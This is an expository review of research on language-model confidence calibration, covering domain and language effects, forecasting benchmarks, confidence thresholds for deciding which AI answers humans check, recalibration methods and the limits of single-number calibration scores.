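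Results on people suggest that a story alone may not be enough to distort how they update their beliefs. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants updated their beliefs about either an urn or a story, and researchers estimated how strongly they reacted, where 1 is correct. Among participants whose answers best fitted a Bayesian pattern, the estimate was 2.1 for the urn and 3.3 for the story. Among those who fitted a variant of that pattern, it was about 2.1 for both. Both groups overreacted in both versions, so the story at most enlarged an existing error.

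To test whether emphasis changes a model's confidence in its own answers, researchers could take questions on which the model is within about five points of calibration and keep its answers fixed. Every prompt would include both the model's success rate on similar questions and its reasons for the answer, but would emphasize one or the other. Because the information and accuracy would be the same in both versions, any change in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy would come from the emphasis.

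## Whether domain matters once difficulty is equal

The subject of the questions, as well as the wording of the prompt, could determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For example, a model might be overconfident about law and underconfident about geography. But subjects also differ in difficulty, and the hard-easy effect alone could produce this difference.

Suppose that in every subject a model gets 95% of easy questions right with 88% confidence, and 50% of hard questions right with 70% confidence. Its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) would be +14.6 points on a law test with 20 easy and 80 hard questions, and −4.3 points on a geography test with 90 easy and 10 hard questions. Comparing the subjects at equal difficulty would show no difference between them, because the gap is −7 points on easy questions and +20 on hard ones in both.

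Questions from different domains can differ widely in difficulty even when their wording is the same. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) used one template, "Name one X that satisfies Y", in six domains. Models were almost always right about languages and rivers but did much worse on regions and awards. Their confidence was also higher in the easier domains.

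### Equal difficulty or equal accuracy

Researchers can match subjects by how hard the questions are for other models, or by how often the tested model gets them right. Matching on accuracy matters because the signed gap depends on it even when a model treats right and wrong answers the same way in every subject. If $a$ is accuracy, $c_R$ is mean confidence in right answers and $c_W$ is mean confidence in wrong ones, then

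$$G = (1-a)\,c_W - a\,(1-c_R).$$

With 90% confidence in right answers and 70% in wrong ones, the gap is −2 points at 90% accuracy and +30 at 50%.

The same confound affects comparisons between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found that models with larger differences in accuracy also had larger differences in expected calibration error (ECE). Once accuracy was controlled for, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two.

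### The same questions in English and African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* applies both kinds of matching to languages instead of subjects. It uses AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that professional translators put from English into 16 African languages. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters got 69% of the questions right in English and 35% in the African languages.

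The study measured each question's difficulty as the share of 5,226 other models that got its English version wrong. To match on accuracy, it started with the hardest English questions and added easier ones until accuracy in English reached the level in the African languages. To match on difficulty, it sorted the English questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, compared the languages within each group, and averaged the results.

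Across all questions, token confidence separated right from wrong answers better in English (AUROC 0.82) than in the African languages (0.60). Matching on accuracy brought this difference close to zero, because the separation was also poor on hard English questions. Matching on difficulty instead left 54% to 91% of the difference, depending on how the study rated difficulty and weighted the groups.

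The disagreement arises because a question's difficulty in English poorly predicts its difficulty in Wolof or Yoruba. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was still 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages. Within the groups, the AUROC difference followed the accuracy difference closely and was near zero where accuracy was equal. So the remaining AUROC difference could come from weaker confidence signals in these languages or from questions being harder to answer in them. Machine-translating the African-language versions back into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the AUROC difference at equal difficulty.

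Across 287 model-language pairs, AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every 10 points of accuracy, and results for English and the African languages lay close to the same curve. Calibration was less predictable. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61% in English to 33% in the African languages, yet its ECE rose only from 0.22 to 0.24. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 82% to 39%, and its ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.48.

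Averaged over the seven models, the ECE of token confidence was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English on all questions, but 0.09 lower when the English questions were hard enough for accuracy to match. Matching changes which language looks better calibrated, but probably not the direction of the error, since the models seem to have been overconfident in both. It also puts English at a disadvantage, because the hardest English questions are by definition those that most other models get wrong, and the tested models answered many of them confidently and incorrectly.

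### The extra error in stated confidence

Verbalized confidence was much worse calibrated than token confidence in the African languages, but not in English. The last column below estimates mean confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes that the models were overconfident at every level of confidence. If they weren't, their mean confidence was lower than shown.

| AfriMMLU | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
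|---|---|---|---|
| English, token confidence | 70.9% | 0.231 | 94% |
| English, verbalized confidence | 71.0% | 0.231 | 94% |
| African languages, token confidence | 35.7% | 0.429 | 79% |
| African languages, verbalized confidence | 36.5% | 0.561 | 93% |

On this assumption, token confidence fell by about 15 points when accuracy halved, while stated confidence hardly fell. That would explain all of the extra error. It also fits the view that small models state high confidence by default.

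Models sometimes gave different answers under the two prompts, but this explains little of the gap in calibration. On questions where the answers agreed, the ECE of verbalized confidence was still 0.105 higher. When accuracy was matched, verbalized confidence also remained slightly worse calibrated (by 0.030) in the African languages than in English.

But the result may not apply to other tasks. On AfriXNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the extra error of verbalized confidence in the African languages was only 0.009.

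### How informative confidence is by subject

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared actual subjects. Four open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (7 billion for Mistral) answered 5,000 trivia questions, most of them sorted by subject. Cacioli measured how much the token confidence of an answer reveals about whether it is right:

$$\text{informativeness} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

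The score measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about which answers are right, as a fraction of the original uncertainty. If half the answers are right, the original uncertainty is one bit, so a score of 0.30 means that knowing the confidence removes 0.30 bits.

| Subject | Llama-3, tuned | Mistral | Llama-3, base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
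| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |

Science and technology had the lowest score of the six subjects in all four models, but the size of the difference varied widely between models. Gemma-2's confidence was more than three times as informative about pop culture as about science, while the base version of Llama-3 showed only a modest difference.

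These are corrected figures from July 2026. In earlier versions of the study, the scoring program marked many right answers wrong because they came inside a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Cacioli withdrew the claim that more accurate models have less informative confidence. The result for science became stronger, because geography had previously been Gemma-2's weakest subject. Cacioli had also called arts and literature the strongest subject for every model, but this no longer held once the table included pop culture and sports. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right.

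The study measures discrimination, so it can't show whether any model is overconfident in science. Cacioli also didn't match the subjects on difficulty. Dividing by the total uncertainty adjusts for the share of correct answers, but two subjects with the same share can still contain quite different questions.

The scoring problem would matter even more in a study of the direction of miscalibration. The correction raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0%, which would lower any signed gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 points. If a scoring program missed more right answers in one subject than another, it could create a reversal unrelated to the model.

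*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how well models put likelihoods into words, also found that the subject mattered for most models, but it found no consistent pattern across subjects. GPT-5.4, by far the best calibrated at this task, was largely unaffected. Domain effects in small models may therefore be a poor guide to larger ones.

### Forecasts by category

A forecasting question is hard when its outcome is uncertain, however much the forecaster knows about the subject. On KalshiBench, Nel's set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead of the requested probability of "yes". The counts suggest that three of the other four models often did the same.

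| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 |

Mean confidence here counts 10% for "yes" as 90% for "no", so it is roughly right under either reading of the scale. Nel's conclusion that the models are systematically overconfident mostly holds, but every model is less overconfident than its ECE suggests. Claude's ECE of 0.120 is probably low partly because Claude used the scale as instructed.

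With 300 questions, sampling error is about five points either way, so Claude's average gap could be zero. But its most extreme forecasts were overconfident. Of the 36 events it gave less than a 10% chance, 19% happened, and of the 20 it gave at least a 90% chance, only 70% happened.

KalshiBench provides little evidence on whether domain matters. Claude was right on 79% of entertainment questions and 36% of cryptocurrency questions, but only 11 questions were about cryptocurrency, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. Nel reports accuracy and Brier scores by category but not mean confidence, so readers could not detect a reversal between categories.

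*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) is ten times as large, with six models forecasting 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without web search. On events after their assumed training cutoff, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall share of events that happened. Scores differed far more between categories than between Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports.

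The study concludes that category matters much more than model capacity, but that doesn't necessarily mean calibration varies by category. The Brier score includes an uncertainty term that depends only on how often the events happen. It is 0.13 if 15% of a category's events happen and 0.20 if 27% do, a difference as large as the one between Sonnet's weather and sports scores. Claude Opus's miscalibration term was only 0.012, compared with a total score of 0.193. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the forecasts were typically off by about 11 percentage points, but the term doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

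The ranking of categories also differed between models. On the same 34 questions, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best category and Claude Opus 4.6's worst. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that calibration varied by category and model, with GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 well calibrated on politics and geopolitics. However, it reports expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

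The best evidence that domain can affect the direction of forecasts comes from human traders. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices for political events were persistently too close to 50% on both platforms. Even with so much data, about half of the raw variation in calibration between groups of trades was estimation noise. In a test with a few dozen questions per category, noise could easily account for most of the variation.

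### Newer models and web search

Newer models did not forecast better on the Polymarket questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about the same Brier score as Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 had a slightly worse one than Opus 4.1. Brier scores don't show whether the direction of the error changed between versions.

Search is a more plausible cause of a reversal. Nel's models had no search and were overconfident, while Alur and colleagues' forecasting system had search and hedged its forecasts. On 64 live markets, that system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it.

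A score of 0.361 can't come from hedging alone. Suppose that forecasts made with confidence $q$, counted from 50% upwards, are right with frequency $a$. Their Brier score is

$$a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2 = q^2-a(2q-1).$$

If the forecasts are calibrated or underconfident, $a$ is at least $q$, and the score is at most $q(1-q)$, which never exceeds 0.25. So without search the system must have been overconfident on at least some of the markets. However, its last step normally pushes forecasts away from 50%, which may have caused part of the overconfidence.

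The hedging with search may not be specific to language models either. The system averages ten forecasts, and averaging tends to pull probabilities towards the middle. If one forecaster finds strong evidence and says 90%, while another finds nothing and says 50%, the average is 70%, even though their combined evidence supports 90%. The median forecasts of human experts improved most with a correction of 1.72, almost the same as the 1.73 that Alur and colleagues applied to their system. The same correction slightly worsened the forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, whose model also had search.

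In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models given news sources and market prices assigned lower probabilities than the market did to events that later happened. This could reflect hedging, but a forecaster with worse information than the market would also assign less probability to the eventual outcome.

Retrieved documents can also make forecasts lean towards "yes". *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found that they raised the forecasts of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in proportion to their number, whether the evidence was real or fake. A model that leaned slightly towards "no" could therefore start leaning towards "yes" just because it was given more documents.

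The effect of search on accuracy depends on the domain. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets with and without search. Search improved all ten models' forecasts on economics and sports but worsened seven models' forecasts on politics. GPT-5.2's squared error on politics was about the same as the market's without search and 48% higher with it. Each category had only 30 markets, though the models forecast each market at five different times. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), search improved Brier scores on the 2026 World Cup by just 0.023. None of these comparisons measures the signed gap with and without search, so whether search reverses it is unknown.

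### How much is left for domain

Accuracy can account for all of the raw difference in token calibration between English and the African languages, since the difference changed sign once accuracy was equal. For discrimination, difficulty in English accounts for 9% to 46% of the difference. The rest could be an effect of language or of difficulty that the English ratings don't measure.

Equal accuracy does not always mean equal overconfidence. In the data from Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far more overconfident on logic puzzles than expected from its LifeEval results at the same accuracy. How easily a model can recognise a hard question probably matters too. This varies between subjects, though it isn't strictly a property of the subject.

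For ordinary subjects such as law and geography, the shares can't be calculated from these studies. Cacioli compared subjects but measured discrimination, and the forecasting studies report unsigned errors or have too few questions in each category. At 75% accuracy, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two subjects in the signed gap would take nearly 1,200 questions per subject, all of similar difficulty.

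## Using stated confidence to decide what humans check

An organisation that uses a language model for thousands of decisions rarely has enough people to check them all. It can instead set a confidence threshold and have people check only the answers below it. This can work even if the confidence is not well calibrated, as long as right answers usually have higher confidence than wrong ones and the organisation knows roughly how many errors to expect above the threshold.

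### How a few points let errors through

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 850 right, and always states one of four levels of confidence. Answers pass at 85% or higher.

| Stated confidence | Confidence after a rewording | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 400 | 12 |
| 88% | 92% | 250 | 25 |
| 82% | 86% | 200 | 50 |
| 70% | 74% | 150 | 63 |

At first, the top two groups pass without review. They contain 650 answers, of which 37 (5.7%) are wrong. The other 350 answers go to reviewers, who could catch up to 113 errors.

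Rewording the request for confidence then raises every score by four points. The answers stay the same, but the third group now passes too. Of the 850 answers that pass, 87 (10.2%) are wrong, more than twice as many errors as before. The signed gap has grown only from about +2 points to +6. The reviewers' workload has fallen by more than half, so they may welcome the change.

Raising the threshold to 89% fixes this, since the same 650 answers pass as before. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that this works for any change that keeps the scores in the same order. If a function $g$ is strictly increasing, then $c \ge t$ exactly when $g(c) \ge g(t)$. A new threshold can therefore select any set of answers that an old one could.

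A change in the ranking is harder to repair. Suppose a different rewording raises confidence in 40 wrong answers from 82% to 95% and lowers it in 40 right answers from 95% to 82%. Mean confidence, accuracy and the size of each confidence group stay the same, so an organisation that tracked only average confidence and reviewers' workload would not notice the change. But 77 of the 650 answers that pass without review are now wrong (11.8%), and no threshold can bring this below 10.2% unless it sends every answer to review.

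Confidence scores can also stop distinguishing between outputs when most of them are at the top of the scale. *PRAIB* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, compared prompts that asked for a review and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A Qwen model mostly gave a 4 with one prompt, but with another it gave a 5 in 77% of its reviews. No confidence threshold can separate those reviews, because they all have the same score.

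### What recalibration can repair

Instead of moving the threshold, an organisation can recalibrate the scores, using answers that people have already marked to learn how stated confidence relates to accuracy. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers:

$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat c$ the corrected one. The number $a$ stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and $b$ moves them all up or down.

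The second number matters for very overconfident models. A correction that only multiplies the log-odds by a positive number can pull 90% towards 50% but never below it. Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got 22% of the TruthfulQA questions right. Multiplying the log-odds alone reduced its ECE from 0.631 to 0.283, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

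The average error is fairly easy to remove with marked answers from the same task. In one model that Zhao and colleagues studied, Platt scaling lowered the ECE on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that about 50 marked answers were enough for a large improvement, though it tested token confidence on mathematics problems.

But Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and the scores often do a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several kinds of score on about 10,700 answers from a model with 2 billion parameters, which got 81% of them right. They measured what share of the answers could skip human review if at least 90% or 95% of the unreviewed answers had to be right.

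| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC | Share that can pass, 90% target | Share that can pass, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Classifier that reads only the text | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Classifier that reads the model's activations | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

The stated scores had the lowest ECE in the table but were useless for choosing which answers humans should check. They took only eight different values, mostly close to the model's overall accuracy, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The two classifiers, which were trained on graded answers, were much better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. They were underconfident, but recalibration could fix that.

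This is a harsh test of stated confidence, because the model is tiny by current standards and almost all the questions required finding an answer in a supplied passage. Larger models can do better. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) reports an AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence of 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on medical questions, but only 0.53 on school mathematics.

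Even a good ranking needs many marked answers before anyone can rely on it. Shen used 200 marked questions per task to find thresholds whose true error rate was, with 95% confidence, no more than 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%. Weak models are part of the reason, but so is the small sample. If an organisation checks $n$ answers above a fixed threshold and finds no errors at all, the upper limit on the true error rate is still

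$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that fewer than 1% of the passing answers are wrong therefore takes about 300 of them without a single mistake.

### Letting the model decide when to abstain

A model could also decide which questions to leave to a person. This makes sense only if its confidence affects what it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that it does. The researchers gave four models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and had them rate their confidence with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option of not answering.

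Stated confidence helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence and question difficulty. They also found that pushing Gemma 3 27B's activations towards low confidence made it decline 66.5% of questions, compared with 7% when they pushed the activations towards high confidence.

This partly supports using stated confidence, because it shows that the ratings are more than a habit of speech. But a reviewer needs to know whether an answer is right, and the ratings predicted that poorly. Their ECE was 0.16 to 0.27. Recalibration cut it to about 0.03 or less, but their AUROC was still only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence.

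Letting the models decide which questions to answer also excluded many questions for a small gain in accuracy. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Assuming its answers were otherwise the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. The prompt may partly explain why it declined so many, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

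Giving the model an explicit threshold didn't solve the problem. The researchers told each model to answer only if it was more than, say, 70% confident, and otherwise to ask for help. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it literally. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its recalibrated token confidence was 80%. For a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, the corresponding threshold was 67%.

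The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. When the researchers tried 20 paraphrases, only 13 led Gemma to decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, as it should have. It is safer to collect the confidence score and let ordinary software apply the threshold, because software will at least apply it the same way every time.

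### Does a correction carry over to new questions?

A threshold can fail even when the prompt stays the same. Shen used the science questions to set thresholds that allowed at most 20% errors among the answers that passed, then applied them to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. About half of the Llama-3.1-8B answers that passed were wrong. The misconception questions were harder, so the difficulty view predicts this kind of failure.

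Recalibrating each task separately helped when the scores contained some information about which answers were right. Gemma 3 12B then exceeded the limit by 0.9 points instead of 12.6, but only 35% of its answers passed, down from 99%. Llama-3.1-8B still exceeded the limit by about 30 points because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52).

Training the model to state its confidence more accurately might carry over more widely than adjusting its stated confidence afterwards with a formula. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They had each model answer every training question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence.

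This worked very well on new questions from the subjects used in training. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains were much smaller on subjects not used in training. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on three sets of questions from those subjects.

| Question set | Before training | Trained to rate single answers | Trained to compare two questions | Trained on both |
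|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training on single answers improved calibration in medicine and law but made it worse on misconceptions. The model had been extremely overconfident on the training questions, so it may have learned to lower its confidence by more than the misconception questions required. That would make it underconfident on those questions, but ECE can't be used to confirm this because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Discrimination improved on all three sets, by an average of 0.05.

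In the comparison task, the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to rate its confidence in its answers didn't reliably make it better at this task, or vice versa. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks gave the best results in medicine and law. An organisation that trains a model to state its confidence as a percentage shouldn't assume that the model has also become better at choosing which of two cases a person should see.

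Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for this uneven transfer between subjects. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, the probability each would give to the correct option. They read each prediction from the model's activations instead of asking the model to state a number. The predictions followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions they followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong.

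Consistency usually goes with accuracy, but not when a model is sure of something false. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. On medical topics absent from the training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of accuracy correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with actual accuracy. It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

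These are the errors an organisation most needs to find, because the model will repeat them for every user who asks. They would pass a confidence threshold, and asking the model again would produce the same answer. The models in this study were all fairly small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may catch some of these errors. But a model's estimate of its own reliability won't reveal an error if the model has learned something false and nothing in the question contradicts it.

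### How people respond to confident wording

People also decide what to check without a formal threshold, by how sure an answer sounds. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured this with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

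The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. Multiplying that error rate by the rate at which people rely on strongly worded answers gives an estimate of how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
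| How often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate for Japanese is about 1.6 times the estimate for English. GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, which should have made them safer, but participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in Japanese, so readers may take "I think" as politeness rather than doubt.

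The estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions and participants never saw the actual answers. Someone who reads a full answer may notice it is implausible. Still, an organisation that tests its warnings only on English speakers could easily misjudge how well they work for speakers of other languages.

Removing the confident phrases wouldn't necessarily make people more careful. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. An answer that passes the threshold and reaches a user as a plain statement may therefore get very little further checking.

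### Conditions for using it

An organisation can use stated confidence as a filter if it treats the threshold as specific to one set-up. It should ask for the score in the same words, on the same scale and at the same point in the conversation every time, because wording, criticism from the user and some irrelevant details can affect the result. It should also set the threshold using marked answers from the task the model will do. Results from a public test are a poor substitute, as Shen's thresholds showed.

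Any change to the prompt or the model calls for a new check. Companies that host models can update them without notice, as *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out, so the organisation may not always know about a change. Running a fixed set of questions regularly is a sensible precaution.

The organisation can detect a uniform rise like the one in the example without marking any answers, by asking for confidence in the same answers with the old and new prompts. If the changes in individual confidence scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 30 answers give an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 4 points.

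Detecting a change in the ranking takes more work, because people have to mark some of the answers that pass. They need to mark about 250 to have the same 80% chance of noticing that the error rate among those answers has risen from 5.7% to 10.2%. Alves and Vermeersch recommend always reviewing some high-confidence answers, both to catch such changes and to supply new data for recalibration.

The best argument for using stated confidence is that it takes almost no extra effort and works with any model that can write a number. Even a mediocre ranking helps when reviewers can check only some of the answers. In the example, 350 answers chosen at random would contain about 53 errors, while the 350 with the lowest confidence contain 113. After the change in ranking, the lowest-confidence 350 still contain 73. So it is reasonable to use stated confidence to decide what reviewers check first.

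Concluding that the remaining answers are safe is much riskier. Other signals can reduce this risk, but only if they catch different errors. In Kumaran's earlier study, stated confidence added very little to token confidence as a guide to whether an answer was right, although the correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between them in the abstention study suggests that they might work well together. Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

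A classifier trained on graded answers can learn from mistakes the model doesn't recognise, though it also works less well on new material. The classifier that read activations could pass 62% of answers at the 95% target on familiar kinds of questions, but only 21% on six other question sets. The text-only classifiers fell to less than 1%. To catch confident errors on unfamiliar questions, people still need to check some of the passing answers against a source other than the model.

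## Reporting calibration as one number

Leaderboards usually give one calibration figure per model, such as an expected calibration error (ECE) or a Brier score. This makes models easy to compare, but a model can score very well just because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question in two sets of 100. It gets 65 right in the harder set and 95 right in the easier one.

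| | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set | 65% | +15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Easier set | 95% | −15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Both together | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

All 200 answers fall into the same confidence bin, and 80% of them are right, so the pooled ECE is zero. That figure doesn't show that the model is overconfident on the harder set. A user with questions like those would expect 20% of the answers to be wrong, but 35% would be.

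The Brier score doesn't cancel in this way. At 80% confidence, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64. The harder set therefore scores 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25. The easier set scores 0.07, and the pooled score is the average, 0.16.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, split such a score into three losses. Calibration loss is the squared difference between a stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Irreducible loss is what even the best possible forecaster would incur. If all the questions within each set are equally hard for the model, the pooled score divides as

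$$0.16 = \underbrace{0}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{0.15^2}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{0.1375}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the model learned to state 65% on the harder set and 95% on the easier one, its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.1375, but its pooled ECE would stay at zero.

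But the Brier score still combines calibration error with irreducible loss, which a user may need to see separately. A model that has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and states 80%, also scores 0.16, although its confidence needs no correction. The separate scores of 0.25 and 0.07 differ only in irreducible loss, since the model's confidence is off by 15 points on both sets.

Real language models make grouping errors of this kind. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, at the same confidence level, answers about popular subjects tended to be right more often than average and answers about obscure ones less often.

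### A ranking by Brier score

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, ranks 15 leading models by Brier score. Each model answered the 200 questions three times, and one human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question. The table shows selected results.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
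| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores hardly support this, since Claude Opus 4.6 leads only in digits beyond the third decimal. ECE supports it better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro comes sixth among the models on that measure.

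The two leaders also reach the same Brier score, 0.103, in different ways. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would score accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.182 for Opus 4.6 and 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 beat that figure by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence between questions, while Gemini made up the difference with more correct answers. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but gained the most, 0.103.

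ECE and the Brier score also disagree about other models. Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE.

How refusals are scored also affects the ranking. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 and is perfectly calibrated on average. A model that refused all 200 questions would therefore rank above five of the 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 69% right. No model came close to refusing every question, but GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals were on questions about the wording of books, and models often cited copyright as the reason.

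Repeating the test shows how much a score varies on these 200 questions, but not how the model would do on 200 others. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws this distinction for accuracy and notes that two models can differ clearly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions. The same applies to calibration scores, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

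### The case for a single score

A single score works best when every model faces the same questions under the same protocol. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 very hard questions and reports one calibration error per model, the root-mean-square difference between confidence and accuracy. The models in second and third place both got about 46.5% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. Since their accuracy is almost the same, that large a difference very likely comes from how the models state their confidence, and it would matter to a buyer choosing between them.

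As models have improved, a buyer can infer less from an unsigned calibration error about whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. One low-ranked model got 5.4% right and had an error of 89 points. It must have been overconfident, because confidence can't fall far below an accuracy that is already close to zero. The leader got 54.8% right and had an error of 39 points, which could in principle come from overconfidence, underconfidence or both, though overconfidence is still more likely.

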